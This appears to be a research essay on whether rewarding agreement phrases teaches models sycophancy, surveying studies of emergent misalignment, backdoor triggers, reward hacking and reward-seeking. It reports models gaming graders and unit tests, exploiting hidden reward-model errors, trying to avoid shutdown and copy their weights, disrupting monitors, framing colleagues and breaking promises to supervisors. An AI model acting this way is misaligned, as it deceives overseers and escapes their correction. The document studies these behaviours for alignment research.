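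By this measure, many designs for a sycophancy organism contain no evidence. In Sahoo's training data, for example, every user was wrong and every prompt asked for agreement. Adding users who are right would help show when the model agrees, provided that agreeing with them was not rewarded. It would not help show what the model learned to write, because "you're right to ask, but it's Canberra" would still match the list.

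### What models did when the reward checked only the surface

*DecepChain* tried to train a broad behaviour but kept getting narrow ones. The model was meant to reason plausibly to a wrong answer whenever the prompt ended in the trigger phrase "What do you think?", and to reason normally otherwise.

They began with supervised fine-tuning. They trained one Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 105 of its own wrong solutions, with the trigger added to the question, and 105 correct ones without it. After this training, the trigger lowered the model's accuracy on two standard sets of mathematics problems by less than 2% of its normal level. The researchers hypothesise that supervised fine-tuning "primarily injects fixed response patterns rather than abstract associations". That may be right, but they didn't test it separately, and 210 examples may have been too few.

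They then turned to GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a wrong final answer when the trigger was present. The model sometimes wrote two answers, a correct one followed by a wrong one. The program read only the last answer and paid in full, although no reader would have found the output deceptive. So the researchers added a second reward for passing a list of rules, which for most of their models were:

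- The response has exactly one boxed answer, which isn't empty.
- The boxed answer doesn't appear in the first sentence.
- No sentence occurs more than five times.
- The reasoning doesn't contain scraps of the prompt format, such as "Please reason step by step".

They arrived at the rules by reading outputs, finding the tricks and refining the list until the model behaved as they wanted. As a test, they also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the rules. This made almost no difference on the measure that the reward was based on, as the model gave wrong answers to 99.4% of triggered grade-school problems without the rules and 99.2% with them. But GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the reasoning looked plausible, accepted 99.85% of the responses from the model trained with the rules and none from the model trained without them, which had collapsed into repeating the question or printing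 scraps of code.

A simpler reward produced an equally lopsided result in a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A researcher trained the model with GRPO on 100 grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for putting its final answer inside a pair of tags. The share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The experiment used one random seed and 50 test problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a ninefold drop in accuracy is probably too large to be noise.

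This result supports the claim that the model learned what the reward checked, but it counts against the simplest version of the view, in which the model learns the words and nothing else changes. Before training in a separate run, about 42% of the model's answers had the tags and 10% had the correct number inside them, so roughly 24% of tagged answers were correct. If training had only made tagged answers more common, the accuracy of tagged answers should have stayed near 24%. Most of the drop in accuracy came within 20 steps, while the format score was still rising.

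Rewarding accuracy alone had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 0.258 to 0.335 and lowering the share of answers in the right format from 0.390 to 0.062. Both improved when the reward combined them. Properties that the reward left out could change a lot, so a researcher who finds that a phrase-trained model has changed in some other way can't assume that the phrase list taught it the intended trait.

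Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a related finding from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning, terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) became 61% less frequent. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

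### When real agreement is the easiest route

None of this shows that empty words are always easier to learn than a trait. Tags and boxed answers are unusually easy to separate from an answer's meaning, since a model can wrap any number in a tag, right or wrong, and the text still reads naturally. Words of agreement are harder to separate from meaning because they commit the writer to a position.

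The most natural continuation of "Yes, you're absolutely right, it was" is the user's answer rather than a correction. In pretraining text, people who write "I agree" usually do agree. A capable model that has learned these patterns well may therefore produce agreeing words most easily by agreeing with the user.

The earlier calculation gives a very different result for such a model. Suppose again that the base model writes "you're right" in 10% of its answers to false claims, but that 90% of the answers containing the phrase endorse the claim. Always writing the phrase and always endorsing the claim now scores 0.76 on the training objective, compared with 0.77 for the phrase alone, so the penalty barely favors learning only the phrase. A model that learns only the phrase will still endorse false claims 90% of the time, because endorsement usually follows the phrase. If the base model endorses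 2% of false claims when it doesn't use the phrase, training would raise its overall endorsement rate from about 11% to 90%, even though the reward didn't depend on endorsement.

The plausibility of this view therefore depends mainly on what share of the base model's reward-earning answers endorse the user's claim. A researcher can measure this before training by sampling answers, using the phrase list to find those that would earn the reward, and having a judge check whether they endorse the claim. If the share is low, the view that the model learned only words is initially the more likely one. If it's high, the reward will probably produce sycophantic answers on the training prompts, at least at first.

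The share depends on the list and the prompts. A phrase that must open the answer constrains what follows more than one that can appear anywhere. Single words such as "right" and "true" fit into corrections much more easily than "I agree with you" does. The less certain the model is of the correct answer, the more likely it is to follow the user's suggestion instead of writing "you're right to wonder, but".

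The results on extractability can also support either side. Cruz and colleagues found that models tended to rely on whichever feature was easier to extract, and in some of their tasks that was the target feature. A modern model may represent "this user wants agreement" about as readily as it represents a fixed closing question. GPT-2's difficulty with counting spaces is weak evidence about whether it does.

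*DecepChain* also contains some evidence against the most literal form of the view. When the researchers trained a model with ten similar trigger phrases and tested it with five new ones, the new phrases removed 98% of its accuracy on grade-school problems and 80% on harder ones, so it had learned to respond to more than the ten exact strings. A model trained on a single phrase responded more literally, in that moving the phrase from the end of the question to the middle cut its effect on the harder problems from 86% to 53%. These tests concern words that triggered the behaviour, not words that earned a reward, but they suggest that a model trained on varied phrases is less likely to learn only the exact words.

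Endorsing false claims on training prompts is still not the same as having a sycophantic disposition. Whether this kind of narrow training spreads beyond those prompts is a separate question, and there is evidence that it sometimes does.

### What the view predicts when the words are banned

If the model learned only the listed words, taking the words away should take the effect away. The prediction is sharper than it looks. The idealised formula for training with a penalty keeps answers with equal scores in their original proportions, and with a reward of 1 or 0 that includes all the answers that score 0. So if a researcher collects answers from both models to the same prompts and throws away every answer that contains a listed phrase, the remaining answers should look the same, with the same share endorsing the user's false claim:

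endorsement rate of the trained model without the words − endorsement rate of the base model without the words ≈ 0

A model that had become sycophantic would show a clear positive difference. It would write "Yes, Sydney", or build on the user's error without comment.

Researchers have to apply the same ban to the base model, because removing words changes any model's answers. If the list includes "right" and "true", the ban also removes many corrections, so the endorsement rate could rise even in a model with no sycophancy training. A judge also has to decide what counts as endorsement. A trained model may well replace "you're right" with "good point" and then correct the user. That would mean the model had learned a wider range of agreeable words than the list contained, but not that it accepted the claim.

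Discarding answers that contain a listed phrase is inefficient when training has worked well. If 99% of the trained model's answers contain one, a researcher needs about 100 answers to get one that can be used, and the usable answers may be odd in other ways. Blocking the words during generation requires fewer answers, but it makes the model change course partway through a sentence, so the formula's prediction no longer applies exactly. For example, a model that has just written "You're" and can't write "right" might write "correct" instead and continue from there.

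## The view that the model acquired the trait

Language models learn from text by many kinds of people, and predicting that text well requires some representation of who is writing. For example, a writer who has flattered the reader for three paragraphs will probably do so in the fourth. On this view, the base model can already write as something like a flatterer, a character who often says "you're right." Rewarding that phrase makes the model more likely to write as the flatterer, and therefore more likely to show the flatterer's other habits.

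A toy calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose the base model's answers come from two characters. A flatterer writes 10% of them and uses "you're right" in 60% of its answers, and a plain speaker writes the rest and uses the phrase in 5%. The flatterer's share of the answers that earn the reward is

0.10 × 0.60 ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.57

If training shifts the whole mixture to match the rewarded answers, the flatterer's share of all answers rises from 10% to 57%, even where "you're right" would make no sense. In an unrelated setting where the flatterer endorses 80% of false claims and the plain speaker endorses 5%, the overall endorsement rate would rise from 12.5% to about 48% without any training on that setting.

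But the model could earn the same reward if training taught both characters to write the phrase more often. The flatterer would then stay at 10%, and the model's behaviour elsewhere wouldn't change. The reward doesn't favour either outcome, so the case for the trait depends on experiments in which training on a narrow behaviour changed the model more broadly.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. A loss of safety training doesn't fully explain this, because the models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models fine-tuned to comply with such requests didn't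 show the same broad misbehaviour. The broad misalignment also did not appear when the training examples gave a benign reason for the insecure code, such as teaching a security class. The effect seems to depend on what kind of assistant would write that code in that context, as one would expect if training selects among characters.

The general lesson may be easier to learn here than the narrow one, although the previous view assumed that the narrow lesson is usually easier. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* found that a generally misaligned solution consistently fits the narrow training data better than a narrow solution does.

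Researchers dispute how common the effect is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced it in a model with only half a billion parameters. Its small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) evaluated more than a million responses and found the effect in GPT-4o and only 2 of 12 open models. Researchers therefore can't assume that a given base model will generalise this way.

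Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They treat character as a latent variable, or hidden quantity, that fine-tuning sets and that then shapes answers on every topic. To test this, they had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant, with 6,000 answers per character and topic. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on one topic and tested them on the others. All three characters carried over to the other topics, but sycophancy and hallucination did so more strongly than evil. Training on the evil answers barely changed the models' MMLU scores, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the result.

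This is good evidence that a sycophantic disposition can spread from one topic to another once a model has it, but much weaker evidence that a model can acquire the disposition from one of its signs. The prompt for the sycophantic answers specified "excessive flattery and servile agreement", so every training example fully demonstrated the trait. The study's comparison models were trained on something closer to a narrow sign, incorrect advice that didn't express a particular character, and showed almost no misalignment.

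In an even less encouraging comparison, Su and colleagues tested older methods for making a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger word appears. Models trained that way tended to open with something like "Sure, here is a" and then provide nothing usable, and their success rate was 0%. The study's own sycophantic models, also trained with a trigger, succeeded 58% of the time for Llama and 44% for Qwen. Although the older methods had trained on complete harmful answers, the models learned mainly the agreeable opening.

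### Learning to game a word count

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues) came closer to string matching, because some of its training examples show an assistant writing to pass a word check. The dataset has 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 harmless tasks. In each, a user asks for something and mentions how they will grade it, and the assistant exploits the grading method and produces lower-quality work. Some metrics concern only the surface of the text, such as whether an email includes polite phrases or a summary uses short sentences, while others are not lexical, such as whether a function passes a few unit tests. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and a GPT-4o judge removed those with harmful or dishonest content.

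The researchers trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B with supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the original models and with models trained on a control dataset without reward hacking. The trained models gamed new metrics, for example by repeating a key phrase that earned points. They also behaved in ways not shown in the training examples. When given a choice of graders, they chose ones likely to overlook poor work, and when asked to write a reward function, they wrote ones that gave the maximum score. The trained models scored above both baselines on all but two of the reward-hacking tests. In a chess environment, a trained model tried to cheat in 94% of games without being prompted to. However, when told to cheat, it succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 27% before training, and the control model had a similar problem.

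GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. It fantasised about a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid shutdown. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and those below 30 counted as misaligned. The reward hackers generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, although they were more likely to try to copy their own weights to escape deletion. Training on the coding tasks alone did not produce this broader misalignment, which required a wide variety of tasks, including overoptimised poetry. The effect persisted when the researchers diluted the hacks heavily with ordinary dialogues.

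So learning to satisfy a trivial word check can change a model broadly, but the trait these models acquired was a readiness to exploit graders. Training on emails stuffed with polite phrases did not teach them politeness. By analogy, rewarding "you're right" might teach a model to look for whatever earns points rather than to defer to users. Even this is uncertain, because each dialogue in the dataset states the metric in the user's message, while a model trained with a hidden phrase list is never told that phrases are being counted. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their tasks were simple and that they used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

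### Forty-seven trained errors and five held out

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran the cleanest test of whether many narrow behaviours can add up to one disposition. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. Reward models were said to like chocolate in any recipe, for instance, and to dislike advice to see a doctor. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in stages:

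1. The model read about 520,000 synthetic documents, such as news stories and paper abstracts, about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered the errors.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on about 74,000 answers taught it to exploit 47 of them.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for exploiting the same 47, and for hiding that it was doing so.

The other five errors appeared in the documents, but the researchers filtered them out of the fine-tuning examples. These errors included a preference for colour words in Spanish answers and for compliments in Chinese ones. The exploitation rate is the share of answers that exploited an error, out of those that could have.

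| Stage | Trained errors | Held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The model's exploitation of the held-out errors rose more than its exploitation of the trained ones. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why it started adding colour words to its Spanish. Marks and colleagues conclude that it had learned to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly. The model also exploited new errors described in a news article in its prompt, such as a preference for the word "riveting", and did so more when the article attributed the preference to reward models than to another group, such as mathematicians.

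The researchers then repeated the training without the documents, and exploitation of the held-out errors rose only from 17% to 20%. The fine-tuning had the same target, but the model had no information connecting chocolate to colour words, and the habits stayed mostly separate. (A few held-out errors had slipped into the fine-tuning examples, but the main result doesn't depend on them, because the rate also rose in a version that skipped supervised fine-tuning.)

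This is probably the most important result in the literature for string-matching rewards, and it can be read in two ways. The more obvious reading is that a phrase list will teach separate habits, because it comes without documents. The second is that sycophancy may not need the documents. Marks and colleagues chose errors that were unrelated in ordinary text, whereas agreeing words, praise and giving in to objections occur together in what people write, so pretraining may already have linked them as the documents linked the invented errors. I think the second reading is plausible for sycophancy and weaker for traits that people rarely write about.

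*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. It replaced reinforcement learning with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The model exploited the held-out errors more after DPO, but supervised fine-tuning on only the high-reward answers made it exploit them less than it had after training on the documents alone.

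Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their data filter let through examples where the model could have exploited a held-out error but didn't. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy that restraint. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so restraint that both share has little effect.

GRPO also learns from differences between answers, but this only weakly supports the trait view, because the scored difference under a phrase list may be a single word. In the replication, the two answers in a pair differed in their whole approach, since the high-reward answers mostly came from a model instructed to maximise its reward model score. The replication also found only a small tendency to exploit new errors described in the prompt, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, whereas the corresponding difference in the Haiku model had grown by 11 percentage points.

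### Training for a warm style

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models on a style and then looked for sycophancy, which none of the experiments above did. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot messages from real conversations to sound warmer, with informal language, an inclusive "we" and more validation of feelings, while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten messages. Their hypothesis, which is close to the flatterer argument, was that warm language goes together with avoiding contradiction in human text, so a model trained on the language should also contradict people less.

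The warm models made more mistakes. Across four sets of factual and medical questions, the error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Several controls support warmth as the cause:

- Three of the models, fine-tuned on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, did about as well as the originals or better.
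- Scores on general knowledge and mathematics held up, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an increase of 6.99 points.

This is the best evidence that training a model's manner can change the substance of its answers, but it is weaker evidence of sycophancy in particular. Most of the warm models' loss of accuracy was general. They were already 6.8 points worse than the original models on questions with no stated belief or emotion, and adding a false belief widened the gap by only about 4 points. The extra errors could also come from a model that had become more likely to agree with anyone, since the false-belief test doesn't include users who are right.

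The training data wasn't purely stylistic either. The rewriting prompt asked for "sincere reassurance" and for validation of the user's feelings, which is already partway to agreeing with the user. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten messages by hand and acknowledge that warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes a sample that fits the rival view. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, a warm model apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. The answer was wrong, because Alex Salmond resigned and Swinney succeeded him. The model also used words of agreement even though the user had made no claim to agree with.

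### From these studies to a bare word list

Each of these experiments gave the model something that a string-matching reward does not provide. Su, Taylor, Ibrahim and their colleagues all used complete demonstrations, and Taylor and colleagues also put the metric in the prompt. Marks and colleagues used demonstrations, documents that linked the behaviours, and a reward judged by a language model.

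When the reward only checks for listed words, those words are connected to the trait only through the model's own answers. The outcome again depends on how many of the base model's answers containing "you're right" endorse the user's claim. If most do, training starts to resemble learning from demonstrations.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from coding. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments became broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. As with a phrase list, a program computed the reward. It mainly rewarded passing tests and couldn't distinguish a real solution from a trick such as ending the run before the tests could fail.

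In one version, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings. In a second version, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the tricks. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, while the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for the Olmo models in the second version.

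| Model and run | General questions from earlier work | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

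The averages imply that the rates on the two remaining tests were close to zero. One test, in which the model can frame a colleague, accounts for most of the total. Without it, the average for the first run falls from 12.8% to 2.4%.

As controls, Golechha and colleagues trained the same models in environments where the tricks didn't work, and the comparisons gave mixed results. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control, but the result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its control had also become more misaligned. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model ended up significantly less misaligned than its baselines.

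For comparison, fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code raised its average by only about 4 points, so these models may just be less prone to broad generalisation. Still, the models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning much more reliably than they acquired any general disposition, and they had help from prompts or documents that a phrase list would not provide.

### When a judge mistakes wording for the trait

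Evidence for the trait usually comes from a judge, and a judge can react to how an answer sounds. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten to include swearing, after two other models had screened out rewrites that were objectionable in other ways. The trained model got very low alignment scores on the standard questions, but the paper reports that the judge was marking down harmless answers for their language. This continued, though less severely, after the author switched judges and added an instruction to ignore profanity. When a user wrote "hey I feel bored", the model swore and offered to help find out why, and the judge gave this 0 out of 100.

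The author then read the 75 answers with the worst scores and found 10 that were clearly malicious, compared with none from a control model trained on the original answers. The effect was therefore real but much smaller than the judge's scores suggested. Most of the bad answers seemed to come from "the type of person who swears a lot", which supports the character account, though this character differs from the cartoon villain of the insecure-code studies. A follow-up, *megasilverfist's Shortform*, reports that the two kinds of model also differ internally.

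Golechha and colleagues had a similar problem because the judging instructions they inherited counted gibberish, confusion and misread questions as misaligned. They replaced these instructions with a stricter standard that required clearly harmful intent.

Training on other harmless oddities can also give a model a broader character, but it doesn't always. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in music and architecture led to 15.9% misaligned answers, while a matching dataset of popular tastes did not have this effect. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* used harmless answers full of toilet humour, and the model produced some seriously harmful outputs, including a wish to hack things. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* tried another harmless style and concluded that not every such style causes emergent misalignment.

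The same problem could easily affect a sycophancy study. If a model opens every answer with "you're right" and then corrects the user, a judge may rate it as sycophantic because of the opening. The score would rise as the trait view predicts, even if the model endorsed no more false claims than before.

### What the view predicts far from training

If the reward strengthened a flatterer, the effects should appear where the listed phrases have no natural place. Suppose training used only trivia questions with a wrong answer from the user. The trained model should then be more likely than the base model to:

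- praise a weak poem that the user is proud of
- abandon a correct answer when the user objects
- build on a false assumption without commenting on it
- do the same in a language that the phrase list doesn't cover

These changes should appear together, since they belong to one character. If the model praises bad poems but stands by its correct answers as firmly as before, that looks more like several separate habits. The changes should also persist when the model is banned from using the listed words.

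The view also implies that some phrase lists work better than others. In the toy calculation, the shift came entirely from the flatterer using the phrase twelve times as often as the plain speaker. If both used it equally often, rewarding it would leave the mixture unchanged. Words such as "correct" and "true", which Sahoo rewarded, appear in plenty of honest answers and should therefore cause little shift, while "what a brilliant point, I was wrong to doubt you" should cause more. A varied list may also generalise better than a single phrase, because fewer characters would write all of it. Taylor and colleagues got their result only from a wide mix of tasks, which also suggests that variety helps, although nobody has tested this with phrase lists.

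A model can acquire a character that appears only under certain conditions, so a failure to find sycophancy far from training would count against a general trait without ruling out a conditional one. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples of a character with a trigger in the prompt and 500 ordinary answers without it. The character appeared strongly with the trigger and stayed near its original level otherwise. In a string-matching study, a closing question such as "Do you agree?" could become a trigger, especially if the training data also includes prompts without the question where agreement isn't rewarded. The model would then endorse false claims in new wordings and on new topics whenever the question was present, and otherwise behave like the base model.

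## The view that training changed something else

Training with a string-matching reward might also change a model in ways other than making it sycophantic or giving it a habit of writing the listed words. The model might become more willing to agree with anyone, including users who are right. It might learn to look for whatever its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards, which in this case is agreement. Or it might endorse false claims because training has made it worse at recognising them or at writing a coherent answer. Researchers have reported each of these changes in other models, but none of the studies used a list of agreement words.

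### A lower threshold for agreeing

A model that endorses more false claims after training may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones. But it may also tell them apart as well as before and simply agree on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to how language models decide when to act, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, measures how far apart the evidence for the two kinds of case lies. The criterion, written c, measures where the threshold sits. For a model that either endorses a user or doesn't, the formulas are:

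d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H, the hit rate, is the share of users who are right that the model endorses. FA, the false-alarm rate, is the share of users who are wrong that it endorses. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to endorse anyone, and a negative c means that it endorses readily. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly before calculating.)

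Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, used these measures to study what a model learns from users who privately want validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to hold supportive conversations with simulated users, played by another language model. The reward was the simulated user's emotional reaction, not a word list. Some users wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model in training wasn't told which ones. The researchers varied only the share of these users, from 0 to 50%.

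They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. The readers had found half of the posters at fault. Two judge models labelled a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. The base model endorsed 61% of the posters who weren't at fault and 34% of those who were, which gives:

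d′ = 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69

c = −½ × (0.28 − 0.41) = 0.07

Before training, the model discriminated modestly between the two groups and had a nearly neutral threshold. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised its endorsement of at-fault posters by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other. Training without such users left endorsement roughly unchanged.

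Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered the criterion by 0.46 or 0.69, depending on the judge. Discrimination didn't fall, and may have risen slightly (by 0.12 or 0.06). If the base model shifted by the first judge's figures, it would endorse about 79% of the posters who weren't at fault and about half of those who were. The model still treated the two groups differently, but it endorsed both more often.

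Asking for honesty hardly helped. The endorsement rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask.

Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. On SycophancyEval, which Mohsin and colleagues had used to check their training, the Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the base model, while their endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. The validation score on another benchmark didn't rise either, because that benchmark counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also points out what the poster did wrong.

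The study covers one kind of conversation and mostly one model, and its "right" answers are the opinions of Reddit users. The model that played the simulated users was also one of the two judges, although the other judge and two human annotators supported its labels. The main result still looks solid, since the effect grew with the share of validation-seekers and persisted in comparisons between models that had moved equally far from the base model.

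*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals. System prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. It may generally be easier to change how readily a model gives a certain kind of answer than how well it distinguishes when that answer is appropriate.

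### Whether a phrase list would do the same

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why their model lowered its threshold for everyone rather than only for users who wanted validation. The user's first message revealed little about what the user wanted, and the model rarely challenged anyone, so there were few challenging replies to reinforce. When the researchers stated the user's goal during training, the model learned to treat users differently depending on that goal. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the base model did.

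As in the hidden-goal version, a phrase list's score doesn't depend on whether the user is right. But the simulated users responded to the whole conversation, and someone who wants validation probably won't be satisfied by "you're right" followed by a list of their faults. A phrase list would give that reply full marks. The study makes it plausible that rewarding agreement lowers the threshold, but it can't show that rewarding the words alone would do so.

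Whether a lower threshold counts as "something else" also depends on the definition of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as S, the average agreement with false stances, and a lower threshold raises S. The table compares the base model from the Reddit study with two hypothetical models that have the same S.

| Model | Endorses users who are right | Endorses users who are wrong | d′ | c |
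|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Hypothetical: lower threshold | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Hypothetical: no discrimination | 47% | 47% | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Both hypothetical models agree with 47% of users who are wrong, but they need different remedies. The model with the lower threshold can still distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, so the remedy only has to raise its threshold for agreeing. The other model has lost that ability, so the remedy has to restore it. Researchers can't tell the two models apart without also testing them on users who are right.

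### Pursuing whatever the grader rewards

A model may also agree with users because it expects a grader to reward agreement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and gave an even number.

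Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip every difficult software test is hacking the reward, but it may be following a fixed habit without representing a grader. A reward-seeker would stop skipping tests if it came to believe the grader rewarded something else.

This difference is hard to observe, because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The measure is the difference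 in how often the copies use the style f:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party prefers f and the grader doesn't

The documents gave the two parties opposing preferences. This solved a problem from earlier attempts, in which the documents described only one party's preference and models tended to infer that the others shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style, believing that users wanted it too. The new documents also never showed an AI following a preference, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

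The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. All four came from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so they hadn't just become more responsive to anything the documents described.

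Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of the difference came from the documents that associated the grader with honesty. Those documents made the model look much more honest, but its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

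The method also worked on two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. On one style of code, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Both models were rewarded by a program that ran unit tests, which is an automatic check like string matching. A simple automatic reward can apparently make a model more sensitive to graders in general, including in ways unrelated to the original exploit.

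The validation on model organisms gave less clear results. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, then checked whether their method could identify whom each copy had been trained to please. The method worked in short Python tasks, but in the other three tests the organism meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the organism, which their separate checks had also found to be the weakest of the three. They add that their fine-tuning "likely instills surface-level patterns rather than deep preferences", so the study also had difficulty establishing what its own model organisms had learned.

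Training on a phrase list seems less likely than large-scale training to produce a model that seeks reward. The researchers expect reward-seeking to develop because tracking the grader works well across many different environments. In phrase-list training, the model never sees the list, and because the list and the kind of prompt stay the same, a habit of writing "you're right" earns as much reward as tracking the grader would.

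The choice of base model could matter more than the list of rewarded phrases. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so a phrase-trained version might produce "you're right" because it predicts that the phrase will score well. Researchers could test this by training two copies on documents that make opposite claims about whether graders reward agreement. A reward-seeking model's behaviour would change with the claim, while a fixed habit would mostly persist. If neither copy changed, the result would be ambiguous, because models sometimes fail to apply what they learned from such documents.

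### General damage

Training can also make a model worse at things unrelated to the intended trait. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, tested three published families of model organisms: models with trained personalities, such as poetic or loving; AuditBench models, which have hidden behaviours that include flattery and deferring to users; and models with emergent misalignment.

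The team compared the organisms with their base models on general knowledge (MMLU), instruction-following, refusals of harmless requests and prediction of ordinary web text. They also measured preference coherence, a score from 0 to 1 for how consistent a model's choices are. Almost every organism lost considerable preference coherence. Many also became worse at following instructions and predicting web text, even when their MMLU scores held up. No organism came close to its base model on the full set of tests.

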